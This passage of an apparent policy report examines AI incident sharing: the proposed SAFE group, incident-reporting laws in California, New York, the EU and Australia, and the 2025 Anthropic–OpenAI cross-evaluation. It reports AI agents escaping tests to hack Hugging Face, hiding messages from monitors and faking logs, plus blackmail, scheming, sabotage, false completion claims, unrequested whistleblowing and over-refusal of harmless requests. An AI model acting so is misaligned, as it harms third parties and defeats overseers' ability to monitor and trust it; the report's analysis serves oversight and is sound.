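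Krell's argument is convincing for agents, but near misses are also the easiest events to leave unreported. A company whose agent breaks into someone else's server may have to explain itself, but if the agent tries a stolen password and fails, perhaps nobody outside the company will ever know.

SAFE would study the confidential reports, look for recurring failures, and recommend ways to prevent them. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) mentions reusable tests, detection rules and model configurations as possible results. It also recommends independent governance, so that no single vendor or part of the industry controls the findings. Government agencies could take part as observers but would have no control.

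Neutral governance would be important because the sponsors have their own interests. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. Its head of cybersecurity policy, Mark Weatherford, said the company wanted to get ahead of a debate in Washington about regulating open and closed models, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). That doesn't make SAFE a bad idea, but a company in Nvidia's position might prefer findings that blame careless operators over findings that blame open models.

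The draft has no safe harbour, and after a month a company's public account would give its opponents in a lawsuit material to use against it. SAFE's sponsors compare it to NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation, but pilots who report promptly to NASA can often avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share, but he was speaking in the scheme's first days, before anyone had to report anything embarrassing to SAFE.

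SAFE was still a proposal in early September, when the Linux Foundation took over the alliance. Virtualization Review's *Nvidia founded Open Secure AI Alliance moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) described SAFE as one of the alliance's active projects. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed it as a request for comments and gave no count of reports. In October, Weatherford said the Linux Foundation was vetting "hundreds and hundreds" of further companies that wanted to join the alliance. This shows interest in the alliance, but joining is not the same as accepting SAFE's deadlines, so even adoption, the first level of success, is still uncertain.

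### A small closed group or a large open one

Trust is easier in a small group because there are fewer relationships to build and fewer companies that could leak a warning. Six members form 15 pairs, so their security teams can get to know one another, while 120 members form 7,140 pairs. Suppose each company that receives a sensitive warning has a 1% chance of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five recipients and about 70% with 119.

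This probably explains why the two exchanges work so differently. Forum members can send one another detailed material, including working jailbreaks. SAFE's participants would report to a central body that passes on the lessons, so most would never see the original report. They would need to trust the people at the centre rather than every other participant, but a leak there could expose everyone at once. Government observers may add to the worry. Meserole asked Congress for clearer rules on when an agency might have to make public what a company had told it voluntarily, so even large companies with many lawyers seem unsure what the current rules require.

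SAFE would reach many more organisations than the Forum, but Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, some of the most important ones, were still outside the alliance in October. When asked about OpenAI's absence, Weatherford mentioned the queue of companies waiting for approval, which leaves it unclear whether OpenAI has applied. Microsoft and Amazon belong to both groups. Amazon joined the alliance on the day of the proposal, according to Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. The Forum's members all build or sell some of the most capable models, but they don't include xAI, Mistral or any Chinese developer. In February the Forum planned to try sharing with a few other frontier companies, and in May it still described this as a future step.

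SAFE's wide range of participants could make up for some of what it lacks. Its draft invites cloud providers, independent researchers, operators of critical infrastructure and companies that only use AI models. Mistral can't see what happens on a customer's own machines, but the customer can, and could report it. Victims could also report attacks. Hugging Face helped draft the proposal after being attacked by OpenAI's agents, and others can learn a good deal about an attack from a victim's logs even if the company behind the agents says nothing. But they can't learn from those logs what instructions the agents had or why the safeguards failed, so SAFE would still need frontier developers to take part.

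In principle, small companies would gain more from SAFE. A start-up like Arcee receives no warnings from the Forum's exchange and benefits only from what the Forum chooses to publish. SAFE would publish tests and detection rules that a company could use without a large security team. But it would also ask a small company to write three reports on each incident, to the same deadlines as Microsoft.

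An open exchange is also limited in what it can share. It can safely publish an improved setting for an agent's permissions, but not a working method for getting biological weapons advice out of a model. Some of the Forum's most important warnings could therefore never go to hundreds of organisations, whatever the legal protection. There is a reasonable case for keeping both kinds of exchange, with the small, closed group handling the dangerous details and the large, open one spreading the defences. This would help a small developer only if the closed group regularly turned its warnings into a form it could release.

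### When a company gains by contributing

A simple model helps to explain why good intentions may not be enough. It is only an illustration, and the numbers below are invented. A company contributes a report when

R + D > F + E

R is the value of the reports from other companies that a company would lose by staying silent. D is the direct benefit of reporting, such as help with fixing the problem. F is the cost of preparing the report, and E is the expected loss from exposure, including bad publicity, lawsuits and rivals learning something useful.

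| Situation | R | D | F | E | R + D | F + E | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company, no protection | 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 6 | 5 | 6.2 | Silent |
| Large company, confidential reports | 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 2 | 5 | 2.2 | Reports |
| Small company, no help | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 | Silent |
| Small company, simple template | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 | Reports |
| Large company, everyone receives reports regardless | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 2 | 1 | 2.2 | Silent |
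| Small company, everyone receives reports regardless | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | Silent |

The large company in this example has plenty of staff to write a report but a lot to lose if the contents get out. Confidentiality changes its decision, but a template that cut its preparation cost by 70%, as it does for the small company, would not, because F + E would still be 6.06. The small company attracts less attention, so exposure would do it little harm. The paperwork is a heavy burden relative to what it gains, so a template is enough to make it report.

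Confidentiality as strong as the large company's would also narrowly persuade the small one here, by lowering its costs to about 1.17 against benefits of 1.3. So the example shows only that a remedy aimed at one company's main cost may do nothing for another's, not that each kind of company needs its own remedy. A start-up that depends on a single customer might also have a much higher E than the table assumes.

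In the last two rows, both companies keep the protections that had persuaded them to report, but they now receive everyone else's reports whether or not they contribute. They lose nothing by staying silent, so R is zero and both stop reporting. This is *free-riding*, benefiting from a shared effort without contributing to it. If every company does this, there will soon be no reports to receive.

Publishing SAFE's recommendations for everyone would make them useful to small companies, but it would also leave SAFE more exposed to this problem, because no company could lose access by staying silent. The Forum might not withhold warnings from silent members either, but it has only six companies, so the others would probably notice if one never sent anything. A company could keep quiet much more easily among hundreds of participants. SAFE could publish its general advice and reserve earlier or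 more detailed findings for contributors, but then a small company with no incidents to report might lose information it needs.

Economists found the same problem in cybersecurity. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models companies that decide how much to spend on security and whether to share what they learn. By sharing, each company can reach the same level of security for less money. But without an additional incentive, each does better by using the others' information and withholding its own, so the agreement to share breaks down. In the illustration above, R serves as that incentive.

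Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, modelled companies that compete for the same customers. They found that sharing is worth more when the companies' products are close substitutes, and that larger companies benefit more from it. The first result suggests that direct rivals such as OpenAI and Anthropic may have more to gain from an exchange than companies in different markets, provided they can overcome the fear of competitive disadvantage, which the Forum treats as one of the main things that can stop companies sharing. The second result fits the illustration, in which the large company values other companies' reports more highly, and is a reason to expect that small companies will need extra help to take part.

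The two papers differ on how sharing affects a company's own security spending. In Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn's model, sharing can replace some of that spending, while in Gal-Or and Ghose's, the two tend to rise together. The published evidence from the Forum doesn't settle whether an AI developer that receives more warnings will shrink its own red team or give it more to do.

Both models also deal with companies protecting themselves, so their results are a little optimistic for AI. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, much of the harm fell on Hugging Face. A developer whose agents mostly harm others gains less than society does from preventing the next incident, so it has less reason to share what it learned unless customers, courts or regulators penalise it for the harm.

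### Warnings that also protect revenue

Companies probably find it easier to exchange warnings when they are the victims. In *adversarial distillation*, someone trains a new model on many of a stronger model's answers, violating the terms of service of the company that runs the stronger model. The copier gets many of the stronger model's abilities without paying to develop them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI published material about the practice within two weeks of one another in February 2026.

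Meserole argued before Congress that copying AI models is a safety problem as well as a commercial one, because a copy gains the original's abilities without its safeguards. Foreign rivals could use the copies to advance their own AI, and if someone then releases a copy openly, criminals can use it without those safeguards. His reasoning is sound, but his evidence of actual harm is weaker. He cites DeepSeek, which faces accusations of copying US models and whose models attackers have used, but this doesn't show that copying gave those attackers an ability they would otherwise have lacked.

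The commercial motive for warning about copying is much clearer. A copier that OpenAI blocks can turn to Anthropic's model instead, and the resulting cheap product will compete with both companies, so each gains when the other also blocks the copier. Sending the warning also causes little embarrassment, because someone else did the copying. In the illustration, D might be 3 and E only 0.5. The large company would then report even if R were zero, because D is well above the 0.7 total of E and its preparation cost of 0.2.

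Smaller developers may see such cooperation differently, because a start-up that trains on another model's answers with permission could suffer if the largest companies defined copying too broadly and jointly refused it service. Meserole acknowledges that distillation has many legitimate uses. He asked for guidance on what companies may share under competition and export law, which he said would be especially valuable for distillation. Members could reasonably exchange technical signs of copying while each decides for itself which customers to cut off.

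Frequent exchanges of warnings about copying would show that the Forum's channel works and that rivals will use it when their interests coincide. They would be much weaker evidence that a member would use the channel to admit that its own agents had broken into someone's servers, because that report would have a far higher E and protect no revenue.

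## How incidents are reported to governments and the public

A government can require companies to report incidents rather than rely on them to share voluntarily. In principle this deals with free-riding, because a company that stays silent breaks the law. California and the European Union already have such rules for advanced AI, New York's take effect on 1 January 2027, and Australia announced plans for its own in November 2026. The intrusion into Hugging Face in July was the first serious test of these rules. According to state officials, OpenAI's agents could break into another company without triggering any duty to report in California.

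### From detection to lesson

A reporting duty is a sequence of steps. The company first has to detect the event, for example by finding in its logs that an agent entered a hospital's server. It then checks whether the event meets the legal definition. If it does, the company must send a report to a specified recipient before a deadline. Somebody then investigates why the agent did what it did and passes the lesson on to other companies that could have the same problem. If any step fails, the later ones usually fail too. For example, if the company decides that the event falls outside the definition, even a very good investigation unit won't receive a report to investigate.

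Existing rules differ most in what they classify as an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine reporting systems in other safety-critical industries, found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Its own definition includes near misses, while most existing laws use narrower ones.

Detection also has to start before anything goes wrong, because evidence of what led to an incident is often scattered and a company may overwrite it before knowing it is needed. The European Commission therefore wants developers to track this evidence continuously, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

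### Who must report, what and when

California's law is Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), and New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. In Europe, the AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how they can comply. The table compares these rules with Australia's proposal. It uses the legal texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). The Australian column follows an account by the law firm Piper Alderman, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

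| | California | New York | European Union | Australia (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | "Frontier AI" companies, with no threshold yet |
| What counts | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Same four | Serious harm, including serious cybersecurity breaches | Not yet defined |
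| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe an incident occurred | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days after the company learns of its model's involvement | "Rapidly" |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | The Australian government |

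Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European deadlines depend on the harm. A company has two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

In California and New York, any developer that trains a model above the computing threshold must report incidents, but the state can fine only "large" developers for failing to do so. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Even for these companies the fines are small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earned about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. New York can fine a developer up to $3 million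 for repeat violations. Under the AI Act, the heaviest fines grow with the company. The maximum depends on the kind of violation and reaches 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

The European rules also cover some smaller developers. As passed in 2024, the AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. Mistral trained Large 4 for two months on 4,000 processors. To pass the European threshold in that time, each processor would have had to average about 470 trillion operations a second, and to pass the states' threshold, about 4,700 trillion. Recent Nvidia chips usually average between those two rates in training, so Mistral probably has to report incidents in Europe but not in either state. Arcee's 33-day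 run on 2,048 chips probably fell below both thresholds.

A smaller company might still come under the state laws by modifying someone else's model. Both laws count the computing power used for the original training as well as for later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model). Neither law makes clear whether a start-up that fine-tunes another company's very large open-weight model becomes a frontier developer.

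The European code is also the only one of these texts to address how a developer should look for incidents it can't see on its own servers. Companies that sign the code agree to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell customers and other outsiders how to report problems. This suits open-weight developers in particular. The work still takes staff time, and the resources the code requires a company to commit depend on the severity of the incident and its model's role, not on the company's size.

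### What counts as an incident in California

California law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is someone stealing, altering or gaining unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, leading to death or injury. The second is harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The third is loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

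Only the fourth category can apply before anyone suffers harm, so it is the closest the law comes to covering near misses. This category excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it, because otherwise developers would have to report successful safety tests.

Legislators weakened the first category so that companies must report hacking only when it causes physical harm, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*. New York's bill then still covered events that only had the potential to cause serious harm. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* recounts that New York later amended its law, and the version its governor signed in March 2026 uses California's four categories. Developers now have one definition to follow in both states, which is easier for a small legal team, but it is the narrower of the two.

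### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security weaknesses, some of its agents escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* dates the start to 9 July, while OpenAI's technical report, published in August, places the attack between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

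Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The first three categories did not apply, since nobody was hurt and nobody has claimed damage near $1 billion.

The fourth category is less clear. METR, which investigated the attack with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That looks like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring. The agents were in a test, but it was designed to measure hacking, so the exclusion for tests that deliberately bring out deception may not apply. Officials could still reasonably have decided that the deception did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. But Snow gave his view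 about two weeks before METR published its findings, when there was less public evidence on this point.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. Wiener has an interest in saying so, but since the attack OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, has also called for SB 53 to be strengthened.

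European authorities received more information. Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents before they became public, according to The Indian Express. If OpenAI first learned of its agents' role on 20 July, its notice came well within the code's five-day deadline for a cybersecurity breach. But the officials described the notice only as bilateral, so it is unclear whether OpenAI sent a formal report with everything the code requires. The AI Act's duties for these models had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

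The Commission wanted more information than the companies had volunteered. Hardwareluxx, citing Euronews, reports that the Commission asked both companies for details of their security, outside evaluations and monitoring. Constantin (2026), also citing Euronews, reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the AI Office was investigating the two companies by mid-October.

Lawyers disagree over whether the AI Act applies. It generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. A Commission official argued that the Act can apply when a model breaks out of a test and affects the European market. The code supports a broad reading because it covers serious incidents throughout a model's life, but it is voluntary and can't extend the Act. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the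 Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

OpenAI's other incidents suggest that the uncertainty has practical consequences. Four outside researchers found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had used a German wiki as a noticeboard from 11 May to 2 July, with 3,103 agents making 14,666 edits. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reports that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI about this, but its spokesman would not say when. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* cites a spokesperson as saying that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems". It adds that the law is unclear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. The Commission had published a reporting template in November 2025 (MLex, 2025), but a template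 does not establish whether a company has to report an incident.

### What the outside investigators could establish

OpenAI let METR and Redwood investigate although no law required it to, and the public learned a good deal as a result. The investigators reconstructed how the agents communicated and found that about 1,200 had discovered the secret message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They could also examine the agents' reasoning. METR judged in its August report that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the test's scoring worked, whereas press accounts often describe the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers. The difference matters to a company trying to prevent a repeat, because hiding the answers would not stop agents from trying to learn how the scoring works.

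The investigators could say much less about OpenAI itself. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. Other developers can therefore learn from their work how groups of agents behave, but not whether a quicker response in May would have prevented the attack.

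OpenAI may have had legitimate reasons for these limits, such as protecting security details or getting a report out quickly. But the limits excluded the questions most likely to embarrass its managers, and a company that invites investigators voluntarily can always set such conditions.

### How four companies disclosed their incidents

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all confirmed in 2026 that agents had escaped their limits, as Fladgate's September round-up records. The table includes the best-documented cases. A dash means the reports cited above give no date.

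| Developer and event | When it happened | When the developer found it | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure | What led to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face already knew of the attack | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | The victim's announcement, then OpenAI's own inquiry |
| OpenAI: German wiki | 11 May–2 July | – | – | Early September | Outside researchers and a Reuters report |
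| OpenAI: Australian health portal | June | August | 10 September | 23 September, by Australia's prime minister | Internal review, then notice to the government |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | Late July | – | 30 July | Internal review after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Meta: outside organisations' systems | – | – | – | By early September | The company's own announcement |
| Google: containment failure | – | – | – | By the end of September | Unclear |

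One company's disclosure can help another detect its own incidents. Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs, apparently in response to the Hugging Face incident, and found that its Claude models had accessed the systems of three organisations. The tests had been connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic published its findings nine days after OpenAI's announcement, but some of the incidents dated back to April and had long gone undetected.

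Detection was probably the slowest step in the Australian case too, but OpenAI was also slow to notify the government. Its agent had accessed a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI took about two months to find the breach, then between ten days and almost six weeks to report it, depending on when in August it discovered the breach. The report would have missed New York's 72-hour deadline, and would have met California's 15-day deadline only if OpenAI had found the breach on or after 26 August. These comparisons cover only timing, because the incident probably doesn't meet either state's definition of a reportable incident.

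Australia's government called the disclosure inadequate and set up a Rapid Review across several agencies. According to Piper Alderman, the government has accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. They include considering mandatory, time-bound reports of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents involving agents, which could cover far more than California's law does. The review also recommends exploring protections for companies that report incidents, near misses and weaknesses, and considering changes to criminal law for serious misconduct. These aims can conflict, because a company may hesitate to report early if it doesn't yet know whether prosecutors will consider its conduct serious.

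On 10 November, the government released the review's recommendations and announced its plan for mandatory rules. The rules would require incident reports, security controls, independent evaluation and published safety frameworks. A new regulator would enforce them with technical help from the Australian AI Safety Institute. Piper Alderman points out that the announcement doesn't mention protection for reporting companies, even though a parliamentary committee recommended it in October. The legislation may still include this protection.

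Ranking four companies by how quickly they disclose incidents gives only weak evidence of why some are faster. Google and Meta have large businesses outside AI, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend on it. The four also differ in leadership, security staff, how many agents they run and how closely journalists watch them, and some of these differences will match the ranking by accident. Suppose two companies disclose quickly and two slowly, and that two of the four, chosen at random, share a trait that has no influence on speed. There are six possible pairs, and the trait would match speed perfectly if the pair were either the two fast companies or the two slow ones. The chance of a misleading match is therefore one in three for a single trait, and about 87% for at least one of five independent traits.

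Anthropic's review probably began because of OpenAI's announcement, so the two cases don't provide separate evidence about how willing each company is to search for incidents. OpenAI's longer list is as ambiguous as any other count of reports, and more outsiders may be looking for its mistakes. Most of the possible incidents have not been made public. Fladgate cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in which agents acted outside bounds that independent evaluators considered acceptable. Many of these may be minor, but nobody outside the companies can tell how representative the published cases are.

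### What the rules leave out

GovAI argues in its September brief that a serious safety failure can happen without any duty to report it or share its lessons, and it recommends seven changes. The legal texts largely support its claim about the lack of such duties.

GovAI wants governments to require reports of near misses. California and New York cover these only through the deception category. The European code requires near-miss data only as part of a report on a serious incident, and only if the developer has found a pattern of near misses that seems connected to it. So if an agent tried and failed to break into a power company, the developer might not have to tell anyone. But a broad duty to report near misses would create work, because agents may test boundaries thousands of times a day. A small developer could spend much of its safety budget sorting harmless attempts unless the rule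 specified which ones to report.

The second gap concerns incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. California's law partly addresses this gap because it doesn't exclude internal use, and the report form must ask whether an incident involved it. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But internal incidents must be reported only if they meet the same high threshold of harm or deception. In Europe, the dispute over testing before release leaves it unclear how much of the law applies.

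Neither the state laws nor the European code requires an independent investigation after a serious incident. Developers investigate themselves, and the European code requires them to include a root cause analysis in their final report, due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed a separate agency that would investigate significant incidents and recommend improvements. An agency with legal powers could have asked what OpenAI knew in May. It would also help small companies without forensic teams, provided the government paid for the investigations. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie, but these check compliance with the law and may come long after an incident.

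Investigators also need companies to preserve evidence. The European code requires companies to keep the documentation they gather on serious incidents for at least five years. California's five-year rule covers only the unredacted versions of documents a company publishes with redactions, so it wouldn't preserve an agent's logs. GovAI wants governments to specify which data developers must keep. Storage could be expensive for companies that run many agents, and a fixed list might quickly become outdated. But if a company decides what to keep only after an incident, much of the evidence may already be gone.

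GovAI also recommends more reliable ways to identify which company's agent did something. The researchers who found the German wiki could link the agents to OpenAI partly because the agents identified themselves. Someone using a modified open-weight model to attack a website could remove that identification.

California and New York exempt incident reports from public-records requests, which should reassure companies worried about publicity. But neither law guarantees that the authorities won't use a report against the company that filed it. The European Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal cautions that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

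The last gap GovAI identifies is follow-up. It wants developers to make plans to fix failures, authorities to check that they carry them out, and other companies to be told what was learned. In California, the Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and, from 1 January 2027, publish an annual summary without company names. New York will do the same from 2028. With so few frontier developers, such a summary may have to be vague to keep a company anonymous, and California's first one could be almost empty. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

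*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends the law's basic approach, which lets companies design their own safety practices while the government checks their claims. But it concludes that California must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws in September, and federal proposals for mandatory reporting had not become law by late November. Both state laws let officials accept a federal report instead of a state one if the federal rules are at least as strict, which could spare smaller developers some duplicate work.

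### Public incident databases

Researchers and journalists can also learn about incidents from public databases. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which was established by the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, and contains more than 2,000 reports of harm. Like similar projects, it concentrates on tangible harm from systems already in use, so it includes little about near misses or unexploited weaknesses. Several reports can describe the same event, so the number of reports is a poor measure of the number of incidents.

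These databases depend heavily on press coverage, so well-known companies are probably over-represented. If a famous developer and a little-known start-up each have 50 incidents in a year, and journalists cover 20% of the developer's and 2% of the start-up's, the database will list ten incidents for the developer and one for the start-up. The start-up will then look ten times safer. A famous developer may also get the blame for a smaller company's mistake. If a small firm builds a customer-service agent on an OpenAI model and sets it up badly, the headline may well name OpenAI. Large developers do have many more users, so part of their higher count probably reflects a real difference in incidents, but the database alone can't show how much.

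Reports from the public could correct some of this imbalance, because a small company's customers can describe failures that no journalist would cover. CSET recommends an accessible channel for these reports. California's law provides one for critical safety incidents, but the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to review the public's reports. The office's annual summary will cover only incidents it has reviewed, so failures that only outsiders notice could be missing from the official figures too.

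## How rival developers test each other's models

Cross-testing could reveal dangerous behaviour before it causes an incident, whereas incident reports come afterwards. A rival's safety team is well placed to find such behaviour because it knows where to look and doesn't benefit from a clean result, though it may benefit from a bad one. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran what OpenAI called the first major exercise of this kind, and both companies published detailed reports.

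### The exercise of 2025

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six were already on sale, and the testers used them through an *API* (application programming interface), which lets software send requests directly to a model. Anthropic published its results on 27 August in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), and OpenAI (2025) published its own the same day.

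Both companies relaxed some of the external filters that block dangerous requests or answers, because these would have interfered with the tests. The results therefore describe the models themselves, and people using ChatGPT may have had more protection. The companies exchanged results before publishing to reduce the risk of serious misunderstandings, and each then wrote its own report. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, helped to arrange the exercise.

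Anthropic relied mainly on an automated auditor, a version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual refusals. Anthropic gave it 250 short scenario descriptions, and it played a user and invented the surroundings, such as a company's files. The scores for misuse come from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 conversations of 80 turns. Claude also scored the conversations, usually without being told which model it was judging, and staff reviewed some of them by hand.

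OpenAI relied more on fixed tests. In one, it hid a password in the model's instructions and tried to trick the model into revealing it. It also asked each model 60 forbidden questions, using roughly 20 disguises. To test for *scheming*, in which a model pursues a goal by deception, OpenAI and Apollo designed 13 scenarios and ran each 100 times. One gave the model an impossible programming task to see whether it would falsely claim to have finished.

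### What the companies found

The table gives the main results. They apply only to these 2025 models, which both companies have since replaced.

| Test | Run by | Claude models | OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with harmful requests | Anthropic | Sonnet 4 rarely helped, Opus 4 did so more often | o3 was about as cautious as Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped |
| Refusing harmless requests | Anthropic | Sonnet 4: under 1% of conversations | o3: about 4% |
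| Encouraging a user's apparent delusions | Anthropic | Especially common in Opus 4 | Especially common in GPT-4.1 |
| Blackmail in a staged scenario | Anthropic | Not comparable | o3: 9%, o4-mini: 1% |
| Protecting a password | OpenAI | Both had perfect scores | o3 had a perfect score |
| Resisting jailbreaks | OpenAI | Slightly below o3 and o4-mini | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worst |
| Answering factual questions without web access | OpenAI | Refused up to 70% of the time | Refused far less, but invented more answers |
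| Scheming | OpenAI | Sonnet 4 did well, Opus 4 with reasoning did poorly | o3 did well, o4-mini did poorly |

Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic concluded that o3 and o4-mini were overall at least as well behaved as Anthropic's own models. But they also grouped o4-mini with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as worse at resisting misuse, so the favourable conclusion fits o3 better. OpenAI found that the Claude models were the best at following a company's instructions over a user's conflicting requests.

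Some of the differences between the models' results are smaller than they look. OpenAI's staff read the jailbreak transcripts and concluded that most of the gap between Claude and OpenAI's two reasoning models came from errors by the automated grader, which had marked some answers as failures because the model steered the user towards something harmless without bluntly refusing. On one set of factual questions, the Claude models made fewer errors than o3 because they answered fewer questions, but their ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same.

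Mint later summarised the exercise as showing that Anthropic's models were more likely to deceive testers. OpenAI's scheming tests don't support this as a general claim, since OpenAI reports almost no difference between the two companies. The average rates were below 25% for every model, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*

### Why the scores do not rank the companies

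Both companies warned against precise comparisons. One reason is that a developer often builds its tests by searching for its own models' weaknesses. Suppose models A and B each fail against 10% of all possible attacks, and their weaknesses are unrelated. A's developer collects 100 attacks that defeat A and tries them on B. A fails all 100 and B fails about ten, so A looks ten times worse although the two are equally robust. If B's developer does the same, the bias reverses, and across both sets each model fails about 110 times out of 200. So even if nobody cheats, an exchange in both directions is more informative than a single company's tests.

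OpenAI's 2025 test of conflicting instructions was biased in Claude's favour, because OpenAI's staff had found the prompts by attacking OpenAI's own models. They expected Claude to do well for that reason. Such a test can also favour the developer's own models, because a company may train its next model to resist the attacks it has collected.

Developers can also get misleading results because they are unfamiliar with a rival's model. Anthropic had built its main test set-up for Claude, and in about 6% of conversations GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes in using tools, such as claiming to use one without doing so. In a separate test of whether a model could secretly sabotage a task, the Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attributed most of this difference to a set-up that discarded the OpenAI models' private reasoning between turns. This probably made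 OpenAI's models look safer than they were, because it hampered their attempts at sabotage.

OpenAI could see more of Claude's reasoning than Anthropic could see of o3's. OpenAI's report quotes Claude's reasoning as it planned misleading answers, while Anthropic had to leave out every test that depended on reading private reasoning.

### What a rival's tests added

The exercise gave each company tests it had not written. Anthropic tested for *whistleblowing*, in which a model reports apparent wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked. In one scenario, GPT-4.1 controlled a city's water supply during a drought and e-mailed journalists about unfair distribution. OpenAI said such unusual scenarios helped check whether its models behaved well outside the areas it normally tests.

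The exercise also put pressure on both companies to publish. A developer can quietly drop an embarrassing result from its own report, but here each knew that a competitor was about to publish too. Both companies reported results in which the rival's model did better, which they would not otherwise have chosen to announce.

Anthropic could publish results about OpenAI's models without a joint exercise. It had already done so in separate research on blackmail and similar behaviour, using only public access. The joint exercise mainly added relaxed filters and a chance to correct mistakes before publication.

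Because both companies tested only public models, any flaw they found had already reached users. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, after the tests but before the reports, so the published results did not cover its newest model. Tests through an API also reveal little about a developer's internal safeguards. They could have shown that a model would try to hack, but not that agents could escape OpenAI's test environment and reach Hugging Face, as they did a year later.

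### Whether the exercise changed anything

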